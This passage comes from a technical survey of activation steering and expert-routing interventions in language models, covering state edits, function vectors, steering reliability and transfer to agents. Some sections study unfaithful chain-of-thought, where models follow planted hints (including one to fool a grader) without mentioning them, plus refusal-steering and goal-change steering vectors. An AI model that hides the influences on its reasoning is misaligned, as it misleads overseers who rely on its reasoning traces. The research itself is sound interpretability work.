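Forcing a model to use particular experts gives more direct evidence about their effects. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B by raising the score of one chosen expert per layer. They compared each chosen sequence of experts across layers, which they called a path, with a random path.

They first steered a colon that introduces a data type in Python code onto the path that colons in clock times usually take. The model then wrote strings of digits instead of a type name. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the characters, but made up only 2% when the colon was steered onto a random path.

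Paths for topics had much less effect on the text. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religion words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but their probability was still only 0.8%. A path built from words about money raised the probability of money words, but they did not appear more often in the generated text.

Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits persist because each one makes another more likely. Steering only the first four tokens still produced 60% digits, but reducing checks in Qwen3.6 required continued steering. Steering the start of a response may therefore be enough to set its format but not to control how often the model checks its work.

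The effect also depended on the forced expert's weight. At a weight of 0.42, about the usual weight of a router's top choice, the religion path raised the probability of religion words to 3.5 times the unsteered level. At one eighth, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts did not have this effect at either weight, so the choice of expert also mattered.

These results don't show that the model needs these experts in normal use. When the researchers removed one of these experts after the router had chosen it on its own, religion words and clock times did not become reliably less likely than when they removed a comparable expert. Other experts may have compensated. *What MoE Routing Controls* doesn't test planning, checking or any other reasoning behaviour.

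A single expert may be too small a unit to have one clear function. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) grouped about 10 million tokens by their path through the middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B. Tokens on the same path tended to share a meaning, even across languages. One group contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues had to suppress 200 planning experts across Qwen3-30B-A3B's layers, and why RICE's two experts gave unsteady results.

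### Combining edits

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) found in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* that activating one expert for a skill and another for a reasoning behaviour can work well when the experts are in different layers and poorly when they are in the same layer.

In one mixture-of-experts model, a layer-4 expert promotes words about time. Steering towards it raised the probability of such words by 567%. Also steering towards a layer-7 expert for number words reduced this increase only to 513%, and the increase for number words only from 19% to 18%. When the second expert was instead a layer-4 expert for place words, the increase for time words fell to 41%, and the increase for place words fell from 44% to 35%.

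Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute the interference to their steering method. Their router places tokens and experts in a shared space and selects the experts nearest to each token. Steering moves the token towards an expert, which also changes the token's distance from every other expert in that layer. Steering towards two experts in the same layer can pull the token between them.

Raising individual scores, as SteerMoE does, avoids this problem. But experts in a layer would still compete for k places and a total weight of 1, so some interference seems likely. The models had only 76–84 million parameters, and each expert could write to just one direction in the activation. The result justifies trying edits spread across the layers of a large model, but it doesn't show that their effects would add up there.

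### Adapters as optional experts

Models without built-in experts can similarly use LoRA adapters, which are sets of add-on weights. For each weight matrix it changes, an adapter $a$ has two thin matrices whose product $B_a A_a$ is added to the original matrix. A router can choose which adapters to apply to each input.

D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAWeaver*, chose among 48 adapters, each trained on a different language task, without training a router. They first averaged the activations of 20 examples from each adapter's training data and passed the average through the adapter. The direction of the result, $p_a$, served as the adapter's signature. For a new question with average activation $\bar{h}$, each adapter's score is

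$$S_a = \cos\big(B_a A_a \bar{h},\; p_a\big)$$

A high score means the adapter changes this question's activation in much the same direction as it changes the activations of its own training examples. The system picks the three highest-scoring adapters separately at each layer and mixes them. The table shows average scores on the 48 tasks for two Llama 2 models.

| Adapters used | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
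|---|---|---|
| The task's own adapter, chosen by hand | 58.2 | 62.7 |
| LoRAWeaver, all 48 available | 50.2 | 56.9 |
| LoRAWeaver, own adapter withheld | 47.7 | 54.5 |
| Best other method without a trained router, own adapter withheld | 46.9 | 49.8 |

When the right adapter was available, the system scored 6–8 points lower than a user would get by picking that adapter directly. Withholding it lowered the score by only about 2.5 more points, so adapters for related tasks were fairly good substitutes. Choosing adapters separately at each layer worked better than using one choice throughout. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, the larger model scored 70% with the mixture and 66% with the task's own adapter, a difference of only about two questions.

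LoRAWeaver's results on new kinds of task were mixed. It had the highest score on MMLU with the larger model but not with the smaller one. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, no method tested scored above 6%.

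## What a successful intervention changes inside the model

Suppose a vector makes a model answer the river problem with 10 km/h instead of 8. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the vector changed a value the model is working with, so that the model subtracts the current from 12 instead of 10, or only made "10" more likely as the next word.

Changing the next step can lead the model to work with v = 12, so that subtracting 2 gives 10 and adding 2 gives 14. A push towards the word "10" would give 10 both times. The table lists four claims someone might make about a direction in the activations and the test each one needs.

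| Claim | Test | What a pass looks like in the river problem |
|---|---|---|
| The direction is readable | Train a probe on the activations | The probe recovers v = 10 |
| It can change behaviour | Add it and compare the outputs | The answer changes |
| It is specific | Add other directions of the same length | Other directions don't produce that answer |
| The model uses it as a state | Edit the value, then vary the next operation | With v edited to 12, subtracting 2 gives 10 and adding 2 gives 14 |

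Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the others.

### A push towards one word

Some vectors do work mainly by making a particular word more likely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector at one layer at a time, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full training. Because it is added at the last layer, this vector acts directly on the word scores. Its largest effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the response.

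The researchers then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Most of the improvement in reasoning therefore came from an opening word that leads into a worked solution.

Vectors at earlier layers worked differently from the last-layer vector. The changes they caused in the final activation had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the change it caused. The vector one layer earlier acted largely through the final layer's feed-forward part and also favoured words about working through a problem, such as "calculations" in place of "solution".

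### An edit the model computes from

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a task that let them test for a state directly. The model reads a sequence of moves and writes down the state after each one. Each state has a visible part with four possible values and a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two versions of the rules, called Q8 and D8 after two mathematical groups.

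Once the trace contained a state, they left the text alone and edited the activation of the token for the hidden bit at layer 12:

$$h' = h + P\big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the average activation for the state in the text, and $\mu(\tilde{s})$ is the average for the same state with the opposite hidden bit. $P$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace associated with that bit.

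Suppose the written bit is 1 and the next move flips it. The unedited model writes 0. If the edit changes the internal value to 0 and the model computes from that value, it writes 1. If the next move doesn't change the bit, the same edit should make the model write 0.

The model's next hidden bit followed the edited value in 80% of cases with Q8 and 91% with D8. When the researchers instead edited a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, this happened in only about 2% of cases, because the model nearly always continued from the original state.

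Two further tests show that the edit did more than supply an answer. In the first, the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, and the model's output followed the new move. In the second, they copied in an activation from another trace, whose next move had led to the opposite bit. The model's output followed the move in its own prompt in 80% of the Q8 cases and 90% of the D8 cases, and the other trace's continuation in the rest.

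Training on written states led the model to compute from the edited value. The original model and a version trained only on final answers stayed at chance on the editing test, even though a probe could read the hidden bit perfectly in all three models, since the token itself encodes the bit. The result held in Mistral-7B, with 93% and 94% agreement.

When the Qwen model wrote its own traces, agreement fell to 66% for Q8 and stayed at 90% for D8, counting only traces that were correct up to the edit. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% of these traces for Q8 and 85% for D8, so the change usually lasted beyond the next step. But the task is artificial, because the researchers trained the model to write out the value they later edited. Ordinary reasoning rarely has a state so clearly defined or a rule for updating it that is so strict.

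### Function vectors and natural changes

Shih and colleagues also built a function vector from attention heads for the Q8 task. It produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the state edit. But only 6–13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that the state edit used. The two methods produced similar outputs through largely different changes to the activation, although later layers could still have turned one change into the other.

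The researchers then tested function vectors on ordinary language tasks, putting verbs in the past tense with Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish with Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten examples with either correct or shuffled answers, as in Todd and colleagues' method. The natural change that correct examples produce is the difference between the last token's activations in the two versions at the layer chosen for steering.

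If a function vector recreates the model's natural activation at that layer, then copying the activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled one should restore performance on the task, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the length of the natural change.

To measure each effect, the researchers calculated how much an intervention c raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. They divided this gain by the gain from copying the correct activation at the chosen layer and every later one:

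$$E(c) = \frac{\text{average gain from } c}{\text{average gain from copying at all remaining layers}}$$

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct activation at all remaining layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copy it at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector at natural length | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function vector at full length | 0.54 | 0.82 |
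| Natural change, stretched to full length | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Another task's function vector, full length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, full length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

Both predictions failed. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

Llama's vector was specific to its task, since no other direction of the same length had a similar effect. Qwen responded at least as strongly to another task's vector as to its own task's vector. Perhaps many large pushes weaken the influence of the wrong examples in Qwen's prompt, but the experiment doesn't test this. The experiment also used different tasks and layers for the two models, so the contrast may not hold for Qwen and Llama in general.

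The ratios of 77 and 26 depend on the settings. The researchers built the vectors from three heads in Qwen and one in Llama, then multiplied them by 15 and 10, values they had chosen for their strong steering effect. The heads also sit in later layers than those where the researchers added the vectors. The model's activation may not yet represent the task at those earlier layers, which would explain why copying it there had no effect. The function vector might then supply a signal earlier than it normally appears.

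Another experiment suggests that the model does not quickly convert the vector into a natural task state. Shih and colleagues added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had built a separate task state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22–24 of 28 in Qwen and 18–25 of 32 in Llama.

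### How natural does an activation have to be?

A steered activation almost never exactly matches one that the model could produce without steering. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, under realistic assumptions, the chance of any prompt producing the same activation is zero. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so they produce only scattered points in the space of activations, and adding a vector almost certainly moves the activation to a point that none of them produces.

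An edited activation doesn't have to match a natural one exactly to put the model in a usable state. It matters more that later layers process it as they would a natural one. The state edit in the Q8 task also adds an average difference, so it probably creates an activation that no prompt would produce, but the model still applies the next move to it correctly.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) suggest how this could happen in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They changed the direction of activations in small steps and measured how far apart the resulting activations were several layers later. Steps within certain regions had little effect, but steps that crossed a boundary between regions had a much larger effect. They call these regions basins because later layers seem to draw activations into them. English and Chinese text fall into different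 basins, and steering can move an activation from one to the other.

To test the idea, the researchers set the steering strength separately for each token so that the token's activation landed in the Chinese basin. On web text, the most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the boundaries affect what the model writes.

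Basins could explain why function vectors work only when the vectors are large. The correct and shuffled prompts may share a basin at the chosen layer, so copying an activation from one prompt to the other changes little. A much longer vector could push the model across a boundary, but into a region that the correct examples would not have led to. Finlayson and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and did not test function vectors.

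Steering can also follow the shape of natural activations more closely. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted a curved surface to the model's activations on problems such as "What is four days after Monday?" Moving the activations along this surface shifted the output smoothly from one neighbouring answer to the next, whereas moving them in a straight line, as an ordinary steering vector does, gave outputs less like those of the unsteered model.

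For reasoning behaviours, the evidence mostly supports only the first three claims in the table. For example, Ward and colleagues found that their backtracking direction changed behaviour more than control directions did, but they did not test whether the model uses it as a state. One could test this by planting different errors just before steering the model towards checking. The model should find whichever error is there if the direction starts a real check, but it may write "Let me verify" and repeat the error if the direction mostly promotes the wording of a check.

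### Correctness can be readable without being steerable

A direction for correct reasoning would be more useful than one for backtracking, because it could make the model continue when it is right and change course when it is wrong. Steering models away from excess reflection has improved accuracy, but only by changing how much they recheck their work.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) searches for such a direction in a four-layer model with 3 million parameters, trained from scratch on ChainSearch. In this arithmetic game, the player combines six numbers to reach a target. For example, with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end. The model can then write "BACK", return to the earlier numbers, and try 10 × 50 − 75. The model solved 71% of test problems.

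A program can label every step of the game exactly by checking whether the target is still reachable. The researchers trained probes to predict this label and whether the final answer would be correct. For final answers, the probes' AUROC was above chance early in the trace and mostly rose as the model wrote more, reaching about 0.94 by the end. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen correct case a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

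They built steering vectors from the probes, from differences of means, and by optimising a vector to make correct final answers more likely. They then compared steered and unsteered answers to the same 256 problems. In the attention heads, which had looked like the most promising place to steer, difference-of-means steering at best corrected 5 wrong answers and spoiled 4 right ones. An optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Steering with the probe directions in all 22 heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7.

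At 71% accuracy, the model would get about 74 of the 256 problems wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement. Steering at other layers, positions or strengths did no better, reversing the vectors did not help reliably, and steering before every step mainly turned more correct answers into wrong ones. These tests are good evidence against a large, reliable benefit, but they could have missed a small one, especially since the reported comparison of steering strengths used only 16 problems per setting.

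A 3-million-parameter model may not represent reasoning the way a large language model does. Nwadike and colleagues chose this size so they could search every layer and many positions and control all of the training data. Those are good reasons for the experiment, but they don't show that its result applies to larger models.

A similar failure occurs in a model more than 2,000 times as large. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after a long trace. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common kind. The signal is therefore much weaker than in ChainSearch.

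Liu tried 29 settings for fixed steering, and none reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. Steering along a direction shared by all the kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The same software could steer the model towards refusal, so a broken implementation doesn't explain the failure. A small trained network that changed each activation differently raised accuracy by 2.8 points, which suggests that the information is partly usable, but not through fixed steering.

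In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) had much better results with a correctness direction. They asked three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters for short answers without explanations, then compared activations before correct and incorrect answers. They steered only selected attention heads, and accuracy on GSM8K rose by an average of 16 points.

Their method for choosing the heads helps explain why. Each head received the score

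$$s = (W_U^{\top}\Delta p)\cdot\delta$$

where Δp shows how much more often each word opens a correct response than an incorrect one, $W_U$ converts the final activation into word scores, and δ is what steering that head adds to the residual stream. A high score means that steering the head directly favours words that tend to open correct responses. The main such word was "To".

In one example, the model had to find how much milk Mary's 30 sheep give per day if half give 1 kg each and the other half give 2 kg each. The unsteered model answered 15 kg. The steered model began "To find the total milk collected", worked through both halves and reached the correct answer, 45 kg. The vector seems to have selected a short derivation over an immediate answer, and derivations are more often correct. Given what Sinii and colleagues found, starting the answer with "To" might produce much of the same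 gain.

An older method, which picks the heads where a probe reads correctness best, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH500 from 40.8% to 23.6%.

The objection about size is therefore partly right, but this may be because the small model is narrow. It always writes out a search, so no vector could switch it to a better way of answering. Liu's model was already reasoning at length. Dutta and colleagues steered models that could reason in writing but were instructed not to, so the vector could switch them to a useful alternative.

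### Returning to the task while still being steered

A steering vector can change what a model writes without removing the original task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain how to do ordinary things while steering every token towards an unrelated topic. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions, it began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, although the vector was still active.

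The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. They used Claude 4.5 Haiku to find explicit restarts and score each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it answered the question. Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all responses. The rate of successful restarts was below 1% in four smaller models. There were no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering.

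Reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the restart need not mean that the model detected the vector. An unsteered copy given the off-topic opening of a response restarted 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. The unsteered copy improved its answer in about 95% of those restarts, compared with about 50% for the steered model. Continued steering therefore makes the correction harder.

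Once the model has returned to the question, the text it has just written helps keep it on topic. McKenzie and colleagues measured this by scoring steered continuations after different openings. The average score was 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. A relevant passage therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from something inside the model, or the correction may simply be a clearer cue than ordinary relevant text.

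There is some evidence that features inside the model contribute to the restarts. Switching off 26 sparse autoencoder features associated with on-topic and off-topic text reduced responses with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features did not reduce successful restarts. The 26 features are a mixed group, and McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a monitoring system. Their count also leaves out responses that drift back to the question without announcing a restart, so it may understate how often the smaller models recover.

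## How well steering carries over to new inputs, tasks and models

Researchers usually report a steering vector's average effect on new questions of the kind they used to build it. In practice, people may apply the vector to reworded prompts, different tasks, models that work with tools, or newer models. Even on the original kind of question, a vector with a good average effect can have the opposite of its intended effect on many inputs.

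### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of contrastive activation addition one question at a time. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them about personality and behaviour, with chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. Their measure starts from how strongly the model prefers the target answer $y^+$ to the other answer $y^-$:

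$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers computed m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. They call the slope of this line steerability.

Suppose that as the steering strength goes from −1 to 0 to 1, m rises from −1 to 0.5 to 2 on one question and falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0 on another. The slopes are 1.5 and −0.5. Their average is 0.5, which looks like a modest success even though the vector made the target answer to the second question less likely.

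Every dataset contained questions with a negative slope, and in several datasets, almost half the questions had one. Questions about accepting changes to the model's goals, which is the behaviour in Panickssery and colleagues' example, were among the easier ones to steer.

The answer format caused part of the trouble. Tan and colleagues had balanced their examples so that the target answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No, but the vectors still worked better with some layouts than with others. They worked better when the target answer was B on a dataset about accepting changes, and when it was A on a dataset about self-awareness. In some datasets, the layout explained much of the variation in how well the vectors worked from question to question, but in others most of that variation had no known cause.

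The researchers also changed the prompts around the questions, adding an instruction to show more or less of the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer, though the effects were weaker on average. The rank correlation between steerability with the original and the altered prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. This is good evidence that vectors still work when the prompt is reworded, but the task was still to choose between the same two answers.

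*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of this kind. At a fixed strength of 1, steering made the target answer less likely on about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

They also tried to fix this by changing the training prompts. The seven versions differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or an answer letter already filled in. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no version clearly steered better than the others. The share of questions that moved the wrong way stayed between 29% and 43%.

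### Signs of a reliable vector

The datasets that steered well had something in common in their activations. Each training pair i contributes a difference $d_i$ to the average that forms the steering vector v. Braun and colleagues measured how closely the individual differences line up with the average:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(d_i, v)$$

The average of several differences doesn't show how closely each one aligns with it. If two pairs give the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0), but each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with that average. The differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have the same average, and each has a cosine similarity of almost 1 with it.

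Their other measure is how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along the steering vector, compared with their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu^+ - \mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions along the vector. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Datasets with higher agreement and a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions that steering moved the wrong way.

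*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) is a longer analysis by one of the researchers. It uses the same model and datasets, so it is not independent confirmation. For most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs, so collecting more data would hardly change the vector. The poorly steerable datasets needed more pairs before their vectors stabilized, as one would expect if their activation differences point in different directions.

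Across the seven prompt versions, adding instructions or examples raised the agreement between training pairs, sometimes so much that ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500. But these vectors steered no better. This may be because every positive prompt then contains similar instructions, which makes the differences within pairs look alike without making the behaviour itself more consistent. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one kind of prompt, but raising it by changing the prompt doesn't make the vector more reliable.

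Braun also found that a behaviour that steers well with one prompt version usually steers well with the others, but the questions on which steering fails often differ between versions. One vector may therefore work on a question where another vector for the same behaviour fails.

### Mentioning a hint

These experiments measured a choice between two tokens. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) instead studied a behaviour in written reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and steered the models to mention the hint in their reasoning. GPT-5-nano judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

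Steering worked reliably only in the largest of three models, Gemma-3 12B. Gemma-3 4B hardly changed on any of the three datasets when the hint came from the professor. Qwen-3.5 9B barely changed on two of them, and on GPQA the change ranged from −4 to +6 percentage points depending on the hint. The table shows how Gemma-3 12B responded on GPQA when the vector came from the same kind of hint.

| Hint | Started mentioning it | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
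|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 22% | 16% | +6 points |
| Answer in the metadata | 19% | 15% | +4 points |
| Way to fool the grader | 15% | 15% | +1 point |
| Unethical insider tip | 28% | 9% | +18 points |

(The net changes come from unrounded figures.) The averages are again small, but they combine large changes in both directions. Some of these changes may be accidental, since any disturbance can alter the course of a long trace.

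The researchers then tested vectors from one kind of hint on another, and vectors from one dataset on another. Where a vector came from made surprisingly little difference. Across the three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with the effect of the vector built for the new setting (0.87 for hints and 0.97 for datasets), but only weakly with its own effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22).

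The higher pair of correlations is somewhat inflated because both effects were measured on the same questions. When the effects were measured on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75, though halving the sample also adds noise. In Qwen, vectors from BBH (a set of varied reasoning tasks) and MMLU had almost no effect on those datasets but made the model mention the hint more often on GPQA.

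For Gemma-3 12B and the professor's hint, the gain was 26 points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. A lack of room for improvement can't explain this order, since the model already mentioned the hint in 62% of its MMLU traces before steering. Hints may be easier to discuss when the model knows enough to reject them. Without hints, Gemma-3 12B answered 81% of MMLU questions correctly but only 34% of GPQA questions. But Nguyen and colleagues also steered at different layers in different settings, so the dataset may not be the only cause.

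On MMLU, steering reduced the share of cases in which the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, from 31% to 5% of all cases where it chose that answer. The model chose the hinted answer about as often as before (35% of the time, up from 32%), so steering did not simply draw more attention to the hint.

### Reasoning vectors on other subjects

A vector that improves reasoning in general would be more valuable than one that makes a model mention hints. In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) looked for a general reasoning vector in Mistral-7B-Instruct by contrasting activations from correctly solved examples with those from wrong answers or strings of random characters. They derived one vector from bAbI, a set of simple deductive puzzles about which animals fear which. It raised accuracy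 on the maths problems in GSM8K almost as much as a vector derived from GSM8K itself. A GSM8K vector also helped on bAbI.

It is doubtful that these vectors represent good reasoning. Højer and colleagues improved maths accuracy by subtracting the GSM8K vector, even though this should have moved the model away from its state when solving problems correctly. Accuracy also jumped up and down as they changed the strength, and they searched for the best strength on the test questions. They did not compare the vectors with random directions, so the two tasks may both be sensitive to any disturbance of the model rather than share a direction for reasoning.

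Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, report clearer gains. During reinforcement learning on maths, they gave a model each problem both on its own and with the first half of a solution. While training the model's weights, they also trained a vector to make the model answer the plain problem with the kind of response it gives when it has the half-solution. The finished model uses the vector without any half-solutions.

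Without the half-solutions, the share of training problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in at least one of eight attempts fell by 21.3 percentage points. Adding the vector restored 11.1 of those points, about half of the loss. The next table shows how much the vector raised this share on new problems, including two subjects it was not trained on.

| Model | Competition maths | Logic (LogiQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
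|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.8 | +9.1 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +4.6 | +7.2 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +3.7 | +4.3 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +4.7 | +3.7 | +1.5 |

All eight results outside maths are positive, and in the Qwen models the vector helped more with logic than with the maths it came from. But Le and colleagues fitted the vector while the model's weights were also changing, so the result doesn't show that a maths vector would help an unmodified model with logic. More varied outputs also score higher on this measure, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment, and a comparison with a random vector of the same length would have shown how much of the gain comes from variety.

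### Styles that fade in other kinds of writing

Style vectors transferred less well. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They chose a layer and strength for each style using the same kind of question. Then they used the vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B while the models summarised documents and wrote emails.

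Many styles weakened, more often in summaries than in emails. Addressing the reader as "you" and organising the text under headings transferred poorly in both models. A few styles became stronger, most clearly tweet style. Different judging models, using different scales, scored the everyday questions and the writing tasks, so some of the apparent change may come from the judging, but that can't easily explain why some styles weakened and others became stronger.

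Combining styles was hard even on the original questions. Adding a second vector lowered the average style score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining the vectors.

The conventions of the new task may explain much of the difference between these results and the successful transfers. A summary normally reports what a document contains, so it rarely needs to address the reader, but it is already short, which suits a tweet. Mentioning a hint conflicts much less with answering a question on any subject. Working through a problem carefully is useful in logic as well as maths. Similarly, suppressing the planning experts that Wang and colleagues selected using maths problems shortened answers about cryptography.

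The way Subbiah and colleagues built their vectors may also have contributed. They averaged activations over whole answers, which Ye and colleagues found to work less well than using activations from just before an answer begins. Such an average could include the typical form of a reply to an everyday question along with the style. Nobody has yet separated these explanations by building the same style vectors both ways and testing them on the same tasks.

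### From chat to agents

An agent's prompt contains instructions for using tools, and the results of earlier steps soon join it. The usual way to test whether a vector still works there is to divide its effect in the agent by its effect in an ordinary chat:

$$T = \frac{\Delta_{\text{agent}}}{\Delta_{\text{chat}}}$$

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows that T depends heavily on the steering strength, so a T of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the vector is half as effective in an agent.

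Suppose a vector needs a strength of 5 to reach half its full effect in chat, and a strength of 6 in an agent. At strength 5, it might produce 50% of its full effect in chat and 30% in the agent, so T is 0.6. At strength 12, it could have nearly its full effect in both, and T would be close to 1. Two researchers testing the same vector in the same model could therefore disagree about whether it has less effect in agents because they chose different strengths.

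Pinto therefore steered models with refusal vectors at many strengths in both settings and compared the strengths that gave half the full effect. The agents used ReAct with simulated tools on about 200 requests. The table covers vectors that induce refusal. The units of strength differ between models, so strengths can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength in agent | Agent ÷ chat | Range of T |
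|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 | 0.07–1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | 0.91–2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | 0.84–10.05 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | not calculated |

For all three models with a T, this ratio was above 1 at some steering strengths and below 1 at others. Two models can also have similar ratios even when their steering needs change in opposite directions. Llama needed stronger steering in the agent and Qwen2.5-7B needed weaker steering, but Llama had a T of 1.00 at one strong setting and Qwen had 1.04 at another.

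A steering strength tuned in chat would therefore be too weak for Llama as an agent, and too strong for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma. The fitted curves still levelled off at almost the same height in both settings, so the vectors worked in both. Pinto doesn't conclude that the full effects were equal, because a model may show more of the behaviour in one setting than in the other even without steering.

Llama is the only accepted case in which the agent needed more steering. Under a stricter rule that excludes very high strengths, its estimated shift was still positive, but the 95% interval just included zero. So the evidence that agents need a different strength is stronger than the evidence that this strength can be higher as well as lower.

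The half-effect strength can also be misleading. In one case with OLMo-2-7B, the agent's text became incoherent at high strengths and the behaviour disappeared again. The fitted curve then put the half-effect strength for the agent 20 units above that for chat, although in the observed results the agent first reached half effect 3.6 units below chat. Pinto excluded this case.

Why the required strength changes is unclear. Activations were 9–14% shorter in the agent than in chat in all five cases Pinto checked, so a steering vector of fixed size is larger relative to them. This is consistent with the change in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma, but the change in Llama went in the opposite direction. Pinto did not steer planning or checking, which may respond differently over a long series of tool calls.

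### From one model to another

A vector from one model usually can't be added to another. The activations may have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same position in the list need not mean the same thing. Researchers can fit a map that converts the activations x of a small model into those of a larger one, $x_{\text{large}} \approx Ax + b$. To convert a direction N, only the matrix A matters, because the constant b cancels:

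$$\big(A(x + N) + b\big) - (Ax + b) = AN$$

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used such maps to transfer a steering direction from Qwen3-1.7B to larger Qwen3 models. The direction, N, was meant to make a model continue its derivation instead of rechecking it, and it came from a single solution to a competition problem. At 35 points where the small model was about to express doubt, a trained network described the model's activation in words. Vitenko replaced the last part of each description, which predicted doubt, with a prediction that the derivation would continue. A second network turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and N was the average difference between the two.

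During generation, the software adds N at paragraph breaks in the trace, with a size proportional to the current activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert N$$

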